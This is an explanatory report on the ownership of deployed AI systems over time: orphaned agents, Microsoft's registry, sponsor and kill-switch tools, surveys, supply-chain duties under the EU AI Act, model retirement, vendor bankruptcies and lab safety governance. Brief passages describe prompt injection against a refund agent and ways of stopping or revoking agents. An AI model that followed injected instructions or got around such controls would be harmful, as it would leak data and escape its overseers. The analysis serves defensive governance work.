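Drift usually means that the data change while the model stays the same. An application built on a rented language model can also drift while customers keep sending the same messages, because its output depends on the provider's model, the deployer's written instructions and the tools it uses, any of which can change.

*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) gave an early demonstration of model drift by testing the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same programming problems. The share of answers that ran directly as code fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code. A person would have ignored the marks, but a program that ran each answer unedited would have failed, even if the code itself had been better.

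A deployer can often avoid this by choosing a fixed version of the model, at least until the provider withdraws it. The other two sources of change remain. Suppose the retailer's IT department alters the order system so that it reports the delivery date instead of the purchase date. The refund agent will now accept claims that are too old, and the IT department may not know that the agent uses the date. Someone in customer service might also add an instruction for the agent to be more generous to upset customers, and some customers might discover that they get more by sounding upset.

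Monitoring the inputs will miss all of this because the inputs haven't changed. The retailer could monitor the agent's decisions instead, but the usual thresholds may be too loose. Suppose the agent used to pay 80% of claims and pass 20% to a person, and after a change it pays 90% and passes 10%. The PSI of its decisions is 0.08, which is stable by RiskTemplate's bands. At 10,000 claims a month, however, the agent now pays 1,000 that a person would have checked before the change.

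A better safeguard is a set of past claims with known correct decisions. The retailer runs these through the agent after every change, and also on a schedule in case somebody else has changed something. This avoids the wait for labels but can't detect a change in the customers, so the retailer would still need to check recent live cases.

The test set also needs maintenance. Many of the engineers interviewed by Shankar and colleagues kept adding live failures to their test sets, and at one company three people met every week to review the failed predictions. At another, each engineer had a slightly different copy of the evaluation, which made it harder to monitor and debug the model. For the refund agent, somebody would have to decide which past decisions were correct, and the analyst in logistics may be the only person who knows how the awkward claims near the $200 limit should have been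 decided.

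## AI agents that outlast the people who created them

The retailer can ask the analyst in logistics about awkward refund claims while the analyst still works there. If the analyst resigns, the IT department will close their account on the last day, as it would for anyone, but the refund agent may keep issuing refunds.

Whether the agent outlasts the analyst who created it depends on choices the analyst made while building it. The analyst connected the agent to the order system, the payment system and a mailbox, allowed it to pay up to $200, and scheduled it to check for new messages every ten minutes. For each connection, the agent had to sign in with either a non-human identity or a person's login. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey in which many organisations used several methods at once. The last column below is based on how such accounts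 generally work, not on the survey.

| How agents sign in | Share of organisations | Likely effect of closing the analyst's account |
|---|---|---|
| Application or workload identity | 52% | None |
| Shared service account | 43% | None |
| The agent's own dedicated identity | 36% | None |
| A person's identity | 31% | The agent stops, unless it also holds a key that still works |

Another 12% of respondents didn't know how their agents signed in.

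An agent can also lose only some of its connections. If the refund agent reads order records through the analyst's login but pays customers with a key from the payment company, it can still pay claims after the analyst's account is closed, even though it can no longer check them.

Running an agent on its maker's login causes problems even before the maker leaves. Microsoft's *Copilot Studio agent security* (2026) warns that everyone who uses such an agent acts with the maker's permissions. If the move to logistics gave the analyst wider rights in the order system, the refund agent may have gained them too, without anyone deciding that it should.

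Keys and passwords can keep working for years after their creator is gone if nobody replaces them. In Baron's survey, a third of respondents didn't know how often their organisation replaced its agents' credentials, and 9% said it rarely or never did. Replacing a key by hand is also useful because it requires somebody to remember that the agent exists.

### How an abandoned agent differs from an abandoned script

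Companies left scripts behind long before they had agents. An old script with a valid password is dangerous too, and much of the advice about orphaned agents applies equally to scripts. But a script does only what its author wrote. If the analyst had left a script that e-mails a sales report to the finance department every night, it would keep sending that report to the same address until something broke.

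An agent interprets whatever it receives. The refund agent reads messages from strangers, and some may contain instructions meant to mislead it, an attack called prompt injection. Microsoft describes agents that choose the recipient and content of an e-mail while running, so an attacker could try to make one send internal data outside the company. That attack wouldn't work on the sales script, which reads no messages and has a fixed recipient.

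An agent can also use its permissions in combinations that nobody planned, whereas a script uses only the access its commands call for, even though it may have far more. In Baron's survey, 74% of respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks require. This is an opinion rather than a measurement, but it is plausible because a maker who can't predict what an agent will need has a reason to grant extra access.

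The agent's behaviour also depends on a model that the retailer rents. When the AI company withdraws that model, somebody has to choose and test a replacement or accept whatever the company substitutes. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) notes that agents can gain access to more systems as people add integrations.

Flexibility can make an orphaned agent last longer, but it can also hide faults. If the retailer's IT department renames a field in the order system, a script will probably crash and somebody will notice. An agent may guess what the new field means and keep running. This avoids an outage if the guess is right, but a wrong guess creates a fault that looks like normal service.

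### Registries and sponsors

A company can look after an agent only if it knows the agent exists. An agent registry is a list of a company's agents, usually with their owners and permissions. Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents, includes a registry that shows each agent's data sources and permissions and flags agents whose creators have left. Administrators can then block the agent, delete it or give it a new owner. The registry covers agents connected to Microsoft's products, so it may not include one that an engineer runs on a rented server with an API key from another company.

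A registry entry can be complete on the first day and still leave the company dependent on one employee. Every agent in Microsoft's identity system must have a sponsor to answer for it, but if an employee creates an agent through an application and names no sponsor, Microsoft automatically makes that employee the sponsor. The analyst could therefore be the refund agent's creator, owner and sponsor, and all three roles would be vacant if the analyst resigned.

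Companies can avoid this by making a group the sponsor. Microsoft allows up to 100 sponsors per agent, including at most five groups, and gives every member of a group a sponsor's rights. It also accepts groups whose membership updates automatically. If the sponsor had been "everyone who manages customer service", the analyst would have left the group on moving to logistics and a successor would have joined it. Groups are prone to the bystander effect, though, so a group with one named lead would probably work better than a leaderless group or an individual sponsor.

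### What happens when the sponsor leaves

If an AI agent's sponsor leaves the company, Microsoft automatically transfers the sponsorship to that person's manager. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* explains that unless the company has set up notifications, the transfer happens silently and the agent keeps its permissions. The sponsor field is never empty, but the manager becomes an owner in name only and may not know about it.

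The transfer could also go to the wrong manager. By the time the analyst resigns, they report to somebody in logistics, who would inherit an agent that handles refunds for customer service. The manager who approved the agent would not hear about the transfer.

Microsoft offers three automated tasks that help. One e-mails the manager about the change, another e-mails any other sponsors, and the third transfers the sponsorship. A company can run them when an employee changes jobs internally as well as when one leaves. The tasks would have caught the refund agent's problem while the analyst was preparing to move to logistics and could still hand the agent over. But an administrator has to set them up, the company needs the right licence, and somebody has to record the job change.

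A similar rule applies to technical owners. *Agent 365 bulk reassign orphan agents using agent management rules* (Pentyala, 2026) describes a setting that finds ownerless agents and reassigns them in bulk to the previous owners' managers. It covers only agents built with one of Microsoft's simpler tools. An administrator can use it to reduce the count of ownerless agents to zero in an afternoon. If ten people have left a department and each had built six agents, their manager now owns 60 and probably doesn't have time to open any of them. Software that searches logs might suggest better owners.

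### Expiry dates and regular confirmation

These transfers all keep the agent running by default. An expiry date reverses the default, because the agent loses access unless somebody acts.

Microsoft lets companies grant an agent its permissions as a package with an end date. Microsoft says the agent's sponsor gets a notice as the date approaches and can let the access lapse or, if company policy allows, request an extension, which needs a new approval. A manager who inherited the refund agent without being told may first learn that it exists from this notice.

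The drawback of expiry is that refunds stop and customers wait if the logistics manager ignores the notice. The retailer will notice this within days, but it might take months to notice that the agent is paying the wrong people. Expiry works less well if the sponsor extends everything without looking, which is tempting when refusing might break something and approving takes one click. The form could ask for the number of refunds last month and the name of somebody who has checked a sample of them, details a sponsor can't supply from memory.

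Microsoft's *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* (2026) announced on 1 May that the company would retire an older way of registering agents on 15 June, and that affected agents would stop working unless administrators registered them again. The deadline gave companies about six weeks to find out which of those agents anyone still wanted. This is a rough way to identify orphans, because important agents that nobody claims stop along with the useless ones.

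*Control 3.6*, part of a practitioners' guide to governing agents at financial firms, recommends a quarterly check for firms in government clouds, where Microsoft's automatic detection may not be available. Staff should compare the agent registry with a list of people who left in the previous 90 days. Once a firm finds that an important company-wide agent has no owner, it has seven days to appoint one or retire the agent, compared with 30 days for a personal agent. If nobody resolves the case, the firm should suspend the company-wide agent automatically.

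The guide counts an agent as orphaned under any of five conditions:

- It has no assigned owner.
- Its owner or sponsor has left.
- Its maker's account is disabled.
- Somebody has deleted the software environment it ran in.
- Nobody has used it for a set period, typically 90 days.

This is much broader than Microsoft's term "ownerless", which according to the guide covers only the first condition. But none of the five conditions covers an owner who has changed jobs inside the company.

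### Stopping an agent without its creator

Microsoft's documentation describes three levels at which somebody other than the creator can switch agents off:

| Level | Effect | Drawback for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Blocks that agent's access | Somebody must know which agent is at fault |
| Blueprint, the template for a family of agents | Blocks every agent made from it and prevents new ones | Stops the healthy agents too |
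| Whole company | Blocks all agent identities from signing in | May break other products and drive teams to less visible accounts |

The warning in the last row comes from Microsoft. If a security team stops every agent to deal with a problem in one, other teams may move their agents to ordinary service accounts, where the next emergency stop won't affect them.

The switch disables the agent's identity, so it works best for agents that have their own. If the refund agent shares a service account with the nightly stock report, disabling that account stops both. Microsoft also can't cancel a payment key that the analyst pasted into the agent's settings, so the retailer would have to cancel it with the payment company.

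In Baron's survey, 29% of respondents were very confident that they could quickly revoke the access of an agent that misbehaved, and another 35% were moderately confident. When asked how they would do it, 42% mentioned shutting down the computing environment the agent runs in, and 7% had no clear method. A drill would be better evidence than confidence. The retailer could run one in ten minutes by asking someone who has never worked on the refund agent to turn off a test copy and disable its payment key.

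If the company has configured a rule for it, Microsoft can also automatically block an agent that shows suspicious activity, such as a sudden increase in sign-ins. This may catch someone who has stolen the agent's credentials. It probably wouldn't catch the refund agent paying 400 customers twice, because the agent would be using its normal accounts in its normal way.

### Microsoft's query for disabled owners

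Security teams can search for orphaned agents with a query that Microsoft publishes, *AI Agents - Orphaned Agents with Disabled Owners*. It compares a table of agents with a table of people's accounts, in six steps:

1. List every account that is currently enabled.
2. Take all the agents outside the Agent 365 registry, which has a separate query.
3. Keep only the latest record for each agent.
4. Remove agents that somebody has deleted.
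5. Remove agents whose owner is on the list of enabled accounts.
6. Show the remaining agents, with their creation date, name, status, creator and owner.

The fifth step does most of the work, and it treats an open account as proof of an owner. Applied to the refund agent at different times, it would give these results:

| Situation | Would the query list the agent? |
|---|---|
| The analyst works in customer service and looks after the agent | No |
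| The analyst has moved to logistics and ignores the alerts | No |
| The analyst has resigned, but IT hasn't closed the account | No |
| The analyst's account is closed | Yes |
| An administrator has made the analyst's last manager the owner | No |

The agent has no effective owner in at least three of these rows, and perhaps in the last, but the query detects only one of these cases. Reassigning the agent to a manager who knows nothing about it removes it from the results, so a company that judged its progress by this query would have an incentive to assign owners in name only.

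The version for the registry, *A365 AI Agents*, has two further gaps. It checks only the first owner on an agent's list, so it will raise a false alarm if that person has left but a second owner is still working on the agent. It also skips agents with no listed owner. Microsoft counts those on the registry's overview page, but a security team that ran only the query could conclude that it had no ownerless agents.

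Neither query can find an agent that is missing from the tables. Microsoft has since replaced the agent table that both queries use, so a company that saved one of them needs somebody to update it. That may not happen if the person who scheduled the search has left.

A list of agents whose owners have changed department since creating them would also help. It would include false alarms, because many people keep managing their agents after they move, but one short message to each owner would identify these. With such a list, the retailer would have found the refund agent in the month after the analyst moved.

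### What the surveys found

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes good security practice, published three surveys on agents in 2026: Baron's report, *Autonomous but Not Controlled*, and the survey behind *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations*. In all three, IT and security professionals answered questions online, and a company that sells security products for agents paid for the work and helped write the questionnaire.

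| Sponsor | Date of survey | Responses | Finding on ownership or visibility | Reported an agent incident in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zenity | September and November 2025 | 445 | 15% said that 76–100% of their agents had a defined owner | 47% |
| Aembit | January 2026 | 228 | 9% had no clear owner for agent identity and access | – |
| Token Security | January 2026 | 418 | 82% had discovered agents they didn't know about | 65% |

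The 9% figure from Aembit's survey is easy to misread. The question was which department decides how agents sign in and what they can reach. Security was the most common answer, at 28%, followed by development or engineering at 21% and IT at 19%. A company can have a department in charge of agent identities and still have hundreds of agents that nobody looks after. The Zenity figure is closer to the question of orphaned agents and is much worse, though even there a "defined" owner may be an owner in name only.

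Some of the Aembit answers are also hard to reconcile. Baron reports that 18% of respondents had no agents of any kind, but only 15% had none in production. The second group should include everyone in the first, so some people probably read the questions differently or guessed.

According to Cloud Security Alliance's article on shadow agents, 82% of respondents had discovered at least one agent or workflow that the security or IT department hadn't known about. This is good evidence that registries are incomplete, but it doesn't measure how many agents are orphans, because an agent unknown to security can have an attentive owner in the marketing department. The figures on retirement are more relevant, since a company without a formal process for retiring agents will tend to accumulate ones that have outlived their purpose. Only 21% of respondents had such a process, and 19% were highly confident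 that they retired agents fully.

The two incident figures differ by 18 percentage points, although the surveys were a few months apart. Incidents may have increased quickly, or the samples may have differed. As the Alliance reports them, the surveys used different wording. Zenity's counted "security incidents", while Token Security's counted "AI agent-related incidents", a wider category. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) also says that every incident reported in the Token Security survey had a material business impact. Most security teams see many harmless incidents, so these respondents may have counted only the serious ones.

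### Why the surveys can't show what causes incidents

The surveys describe whole organisations and don't compare agents that have an owner with agents that have none. This is the main reason their results, even taken together, can't show that missing owners cause incidents.

Suppose every agent has a 1% chance of causing an incident each year, whether or not anyone owns it. A company with 20 agents then has an 18% chance of at least one incident, and a company with 200 agents has an 87% chance. The larger company will probably also have more agents without owners, because it has more agents to track. In a survey, companies with many orphaned agents would therefore show more incidents, even though ownership makes no difference in this example.

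The cause could also run in the other direction, since investigators search a company's systems after an incident and discover agents that nobody had listed. Careful companies may also report more incidents and more unlisted agents because they look harder.

The sponsors' involvement is another reason for caution, though the numbers may still be accurate. The Alliance's own analysts interpreted the data, but a company that sells a remedy benefits from questions that reveal the problem. People who already worry about agents may also be more likely to answer. Microsoft could produce much better evidence because it has both ownership records and security alerts for many companies' agents, so it could check whether alerts become more common after an owner leaves.

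### McHire's test account

Few detailed public accounts describe an orphaned agent causing harm. Microsoft lists orphaned agents among ten mistakes it sees in real companies, but it gives no count and describes no resulting incident. The best-documented related case is McHire, a hiring service that 90% of McDonald's franchisees use. Applicants chat with a bot called Olivia, which another company, Paradox.ai, built and runs.

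*Would you like an IDOR with that?* describes how two security researchers, Carroll and Curry, examined the service in June 2025 after reading complaints that the bot gave nonsensical answers. The sign-in page had a small link for Paradox.ai's staff. The researchers typed "123456" as both username and password, and the site let them in as administrators of a test restaurant whose only employees worked for Paradox.ai. According to *Communications of the ACM*, Paradox.ai had set up the account in 2019, so it had been open for about six years.

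The account alone gave the researchers little useful information. But when they applied for a job at the test restaurant and viewed their application, they saw that the site retrieved it by number, roughly 64,185,742. They tried a lower number and got a real applicant's name and contact details, because the site never checked whether a user was allowed to see the record they requested. The researchers concluded that anyone with an account could have read the data of more than 64 million applicants, a figure that seems to be based on the application numbers.

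The repair was quick once the researchers reported the problem. They wrote to both companies at 5:46 p.m. on 30 June, and the password had stopped working by 7:31. Paradox.ai confirmed the next evening that it had fixed the rest. Reaching the right people was harder, because the researchers found no public contact for security reports and had to e-mail staff more or less at random. Krebs on Security (2025) quotes Paradox.ai as saying it was confident that no other outsider had used the account.

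The chatbot, Olivia, played almost no part in the McHire incident, though it is often told as a story about AI. The researchers tried to manipulate Olivia and failed, apparently because it could give only preset replies. SC Media reports that Paradox.ai blamed an old password and a fault in the site's software. The service had an owner that could repair it within about a day, but one forgotten account inside it had no effective owner. None of the published reports says whether the person who created that account had left or had just stopped thinking about it.

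The case is therefore good evidence that unused credentials can stay open for years at a company with a working security team, and that an outsider may find them first. It provides little evidence about whether an agent becomes more dangerous when its creator leaves. It also shows a limit of the controls described above. McDonald's would not have found the account by checking its agents against its list of former employees, even every week, because the account belonged to its supplier.

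## Models and services that pass between organisations

McHire involved a customer and a supplier. Many AI products involve three companies: one trains a general model, another builds a product on it, and a third uses the product. Researchers call this an AI supply chain. Each company may look after its own part well while nobody is responsible for how the parts behave together.

### What each company can see, change and stop

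Suppose the retailer also buys a tool that ranks job applicants. A software vendor built the tool on a language model it rents from an AI company.

| | AI company | Vendor | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can see | How the model changed between versions | The tool's instructions, scores and settings | The applicants, and how well the people it hires do |
| Can change | The model | The instructions, and which model the tool uses | The cut-off score, and who checks the ranking |
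| Can stop | The model, for every customer | The tool, for every customer | Its own use of the tool |

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the European regulation think tank CERRE, describes a similar tool whose accuracy changes significantly when the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one. The retailer has changed nothing and may not know about the upgrade. If the tool starts ranking good applicants too low, the retailer is unlikely to notice because it never meets them.

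CERRE's hospital example is harder because every product works. System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery. System C, from another vendor, monitors patients on the ward afterwards and uses A's estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm. A's vendor then recalibrates A on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. But C's vendor tested C with the old scores. If some patients move from high risk to low, C will wait longer before it warns a nurse about them. Only the hospital can see both systems, and only if someone there oversees the whole pathway, not just the separate products.

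*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why an organisation using a system may not know about a risk that arose earlier in the supply chain. A supplier may keep the information confidential, it may not know that it created the risk, or the risk may appear only when several companies' components interact. A contract that requires disclosure helps with the first problem but much less with the other two, because a supplier can't warn a customer about an effect on another company's component that it has never seen.

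### How developers understand their part

For *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers from industry, universities and open-source projects about the questions in responsible-AI guidelines, which ask engineers to consider how their systems might cause harm. The engineers often felt that addressing these questions was beyond their power or ability, or was not their job. Many thought the work belonged to whoever came before or after them in the chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarises the result as people taking responsibility only for the components they directly control.

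This is a reasonable attitude for any one engineer, because somebody who maintains a speech-recognition library can't study every product that includes it. But the engineers at each company further down the chain can say the same. The interviews are good evidence of how developers think about responsibility, but they don't show how often faults go unrepaired because of that thinking.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the outcome as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which it is hard to find the party with the power to fix a problem. The Azure engineers were in a similar position when each truthfully reported that their own component was working. But they had one employer, which could put them all on the same call, whereas a retailer can't make its vendor's supplier join one.

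### Provider and deployer duties in the EU

The European Union's AI Act deals with this by assigning duties to roles. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, while the deployer uses it. The strictest rules cover high-risk systems, which include tools for hiring, education and critical infrastructure, and many medical devices. The hiring tool's vendor is its provider and the retailer is its deployer. The refund agent is probably not high-risk, so most of what follows would not apply to it.

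A provider must have a high-risk system assessed before selling it, then collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as customers use it. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out what the deployer must do:

- follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system;
- assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them;
- keep the system's logs for at least six months, where it controls them;
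- stop using the system if it seems to present a risk, and tell the provider and the authorities;
- report a serious incident to the provider immediately, and then to the authorities.

The second duty nearly requires a real owner. A nominal owner without time or authority would not satisfy it, but an inspector could not tell this from the name in the register alone.

The provider must in turn report serious incidents to the authorities. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, it generally has 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, but only 10 if someone has died and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It must then investigate and take corrective action.

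If the deployer can't reach the provider, these duties pass to the deployer. *EU AI Act unpacked*, the law firm Freshfields' guide to the Commission's draft guidance, notes that a provider counts as unreachable if it doesn't answer within 24 hours. The authorities will therefore still hear about an incident when a product's maker has gone out of business. But a hospital can hardly investigate a model it can't access, and the most useful corrective action it can take is to switch the system off.

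### When a deployer becomes a provider

According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, or substantially modifies a high-risk system. A modification is substantial if the original assessment didn't foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose.

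The third route needs no technical change to the model. If the retailer instructed the language model behind its refund agent to filter CVs, the retailer would become the provider of a high-risk hiring system. The second route can be almost as easy. In another of CERRE's examples, a human resources department extends a hiring tool to employees who want promotion, gives it their performance reviews and attendance records, and adds video analysis. CERRE thinks this is likely to count as a substantial modification. The people who make such a change may not know that it alters their employer's legal role.

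The original provider then stops being the provider of that system but must help its successor by handing over technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. Most of the handovers in Robillard's interviews included much less. However, a company that has clearly specified that its system is not to become a high-risk one owes its successor none of this. This exception could remove most of the rule's value, because an AI company could put such a sentence in its standard terms, and a customer who ignored it would have all of a provider's duties and little of the information needed to perform them.

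A company can make smaller changes to a general-purpose model without becoming the provider of a new one, as the law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The Act doesn't settle who must then update the model's documentation, so possibly nobody will.

### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The EU postponed many of these duties in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The same amendment allowed fines for companies that fail to help a new provider or to make the required agreements with their suppliers.

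| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Provider and deployer duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Incident reporting | 2 August 2026 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the August 2026 date for incident reporting, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* gives the same date for reporting and for monitoring after sale, in the case of AI in regulated products. These duties may have little effect yet, because the rules that define a high-risk system start only in December 2027.

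The treatment of older systems matters more for orphans. Unless it is intended for public authorities, a high-risk system already in use when the main rules start comes under the Act only if somebody significantly changes its design later. A hiring tool that nobody has touched since 2026 could therefore stay exempt for as long as it keeps running, while a new owner who redesigned its worst parts might bring it under the full set of duties. This rewards leaving an orphaned system alone, although there is a good reason not to apply new rules to old products overnight.

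### Open-weight models without a maintainer

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download and run it. A company that has downloaded a copy can keep it, but nobody has to answer the company's questions about it, and the developer may have moved on to other work within months.

Most of these models are on the sharing platform Hugging Face. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023) examined records of more than 380,000 models and estimated how well their authors maintained them, partly from their change histories. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (2024) extended this work by following changes and releases over time. As with abandoned files, it is hard to tell from such records whether a model was neglected or finished, and it is probably harder for models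 than for files. Programmers can repair a few lines of a program, but developers often leave a published model's parameters unchanged and release a successor instead.

A deployer needs to know whether anyone would respond to a report of a serious fault, and a history of changes is a weak guide to that. The AI Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and help they will give. The Act exempts suppliers of free, open-source components, but not those of general-purpose models. If the group that published such a model has dissolved, the provider has no one with whom to make the agreement.

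Somebody else can also take over an abandoned name. Hugging Face identifies a model by its author's account name followed by the model's name. *Model Namespace Reuse*, a 2025 report by Unit 42, a security company's research arm, found that when an author deleted an account, another person could register the same name and publish a different model at the old address. Software that fetched the model by name alone would then get the replacement, which could be malicious. Unit 42 reported the problem to Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, and warned that it remained a threat to any organisation that fetches models this way.

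A company can protect itself by keeping its own copy of each model and specifying an exact version. Both are easy, but someone has to know that the dependency exists. The software most at risk is a pipeline that has fetched the same model automatically for years without anyone checking it.

### When the provider withdraws a model

A company that rents its model depends on an owner that can retire it. Notice periods differ between providers and can be short. In 2025, for example, Anthropic promised in its documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model.

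Suppose the AI company gives the retailer 60 days to switch models. Somebody has to run the refund agent's test cases on a replacement model and compare the decisions, especially those near the $200 limit. They also need to check that the new model uses the order and payment systems correctly, answers in a format the other software can read, and resists customers who try to mislead it. They may have to rewrite instructions tuned to the old model's behaviour, then run the tests again.

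Sixty days' notice is enough for an attentive owner of a small agent, but it is tight for a bank that uses a rented model to help detect card fraud, because disputes arrive late. The bank would have to run the old and new models side by side almost from the day the notice arrived, and would still have to decide before all the results were in. If the system is high-risk, changing the model may also count as a substantial modification and require a new assessment. CERRE's analysis suggests avoiding this by planning for such changes in the original assessment.

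The notice may not reach the right person. For the refund agent, it would go to whoever opened the account with the AI company, probably the analyst. If nobody acts on it, the agent will either stop on the retirement date or continue with whatever model the provider substitutes. Stopping is more disruptive, but the retailer will then find out that the agent has no owner.

### When the company fails

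Character.AI, a service where users create and talk to chatbot characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It had faced lawsuits over harm to children, including cases in which children had died. The company kept the service running while it looked for a buyer.

*Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was incorporated on 13 November, and that Character.AI named it as an initial bidder the next day without saying who was behind it. After the judge insisted on a name, the backer turned out to be Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai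 sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). As of 5 December the sale still needed the court's approval, with a hearing due on 7 and 8 December and completion planned for about the end of the month.

Most of the dispute has been about data. State attorneys general say the sale involves the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. They also say the company promised users it would never sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). The company says its privacy policy allows the transfer. According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), 39 states and the US Trustee, the official who oversees bankruptcies, asked the court to appoint an independent privacy adviser. The judge encouraged the company to consider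 one but didn't require it.

Under the terms of the sale, adults' accounts and chats move to the buyer with the platform, but those of under-18s do not. This protects only the children the company has identified. If a 15-year-old gave a false age and was not detected, their account and chats would also move to the buyer.

Much less is public about who will keep users safe. The company said in its announcement that the buyer is committed to maintaining its safety standards, but it didn't say who will do the work or whether the present safety staff will stay. The buyer will get the models, apps and brand, but knowledge of which characters caused trouble and why the company set its filters as it did may leave with the employees. Buyers in such sales can usually take the assets free of many old claims, so the organisation liable for past harm may no longer be the one that can prevent more.

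Still, Character.AI's users will probably have a service with an owner, whereas families who bought Moxie came closer to having an orphaned system. Moxie was a $799 robot that used language models on remote servers to talk with young children and help them practise social skills. In December 2024 its maker, Embodied, announced that it was closing after a funding round fell through, so the robots would soon stop working. It told most owners not to expect refunds.

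Embodied then prepared a last update and published OpenMoxie, software that let owners run a replacement server on a home computer. This could keep the robot talking, but only for families with the technical skills to set it up. The child's conversations then went through the parent's own account with an AI company, and the parent took over the maker's safety work, including instructing the robot on how to speak to a child and noticing unsuitable answers.

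### Which remedies would help

Contracts can set a notice period, require the supplier to announce changes, and name a contact for incidents. The AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI Act, may publish voluntary model terms for agreements between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers. These would help small companies that can't negotiate with a large supplier. Contracts offer the least protection when the supplier goes bankrupt, because a bankrupt company can often abandon a contract and leave the customer to claim damages alongside its other creditors.

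**Escrow** is meant for that situation. The supplier deposits its code, and perhaps its model, with a third party that releases them to the customer if the supplier closes. This could work for the hiring tool, whose vendor is small and whose code an engineer could learn. It is less realistic for the language model the tool runs on, since a leading AI company is unlikely to deposit its most valuable asset for one retailer's benefit. The deposit also has to be current and complete, and the customer can't know that it is without trying to build the product from it.

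**Released weights** go further, because every user gets a copy. This solves the problem of access, but someone still has to maintain the model, as with OpenMoxie. A hospital with the skills to run and test a model would gain a lot from released weights, while a shop with no engineers would gain almost nothing.

An **exit plan** costs the least and covers withdrawal as well as bankruptcy. For the refund agent, it might fit on one page that lists which model the agent uses, who receives the provider's notices, where the test cases are, which second model has already passed them, and how staff would handle refunds by hand for a week. The retailer should try the manual process once, on a quiet day, because the staff who used to process refunds may have left since the agent took over.

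## Responsibility for safety inside AI laboratories

The retailer's contracts and exit plan treat the AI company as a single owner, but inside a frontier laboratory (a company that develops the most capable models), different people are responsible for different parts of the work. Suppose the company wants to know whether a new model could help somebody make a biological weapon. One team trains the model, another tests it and a third writes the report. All three can do good work and the model may still help an attacker, perhaps because the test left out the question the attacker would ask. Someone who owned the safety outcome would be responsible for whether the model helps an attacker, as well as for the test and the report, and would need the authority to delay the model's release or withdraw the model later.

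### Who decides on a release

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) publish descriptions of who is responsible for safety. These are good evidence of formal roles, but they are the companies' own accounts and don't show how a company would settle a dispute over a particular release. The table combines Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google's account of its governance (2026), with details of Google's safety reviews from SiliconANGLE (2025).

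| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assesses risk | Internal experts | Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff | Internal teams, in safety case reviews |
| Decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership | Launch Review forum |
| Oversees | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Board's Safety and Security Committee | AGI Futures Council, in a broader role |
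| Models used only inside the company | Risk analysis if the model is significantly riskier than earlier ones | Safeguards during development if the model reaches the "Critical" level | Safety case review for large internal rollouts above set capability levels |

Anthropic comes closest to naming an owner. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions on development and deployment, oversees whether safety work has enough resources, and receives reports of violations of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. But the officer is responsible for implementing the policy, which is a narrower job than answering for what the models do. Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year, which covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were good. The officer shares the final decision with the chief executive, and the policy has no rule for resolving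 disagreements between them.

Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, usually hear about a decision after it has been made. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a risk report, according to Anthropic (2026). The board and the Trust must approve a report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the marginal-risk argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

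Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, because if a careful company paused, less careful ones might set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic can now report that it considers industry-wide risk unacceptably high and still proceed. The reasoning may be sound, but if every laboratory follows it, none takes responsibility for the industry's combined risk.

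At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations, which the company's leaders may reject, although the board committee can delay a release until it is satisfied, according to OpenAI (2025). The committee can use that power only if somebody tells it about the problem in time. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI announced it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so these roles may change.

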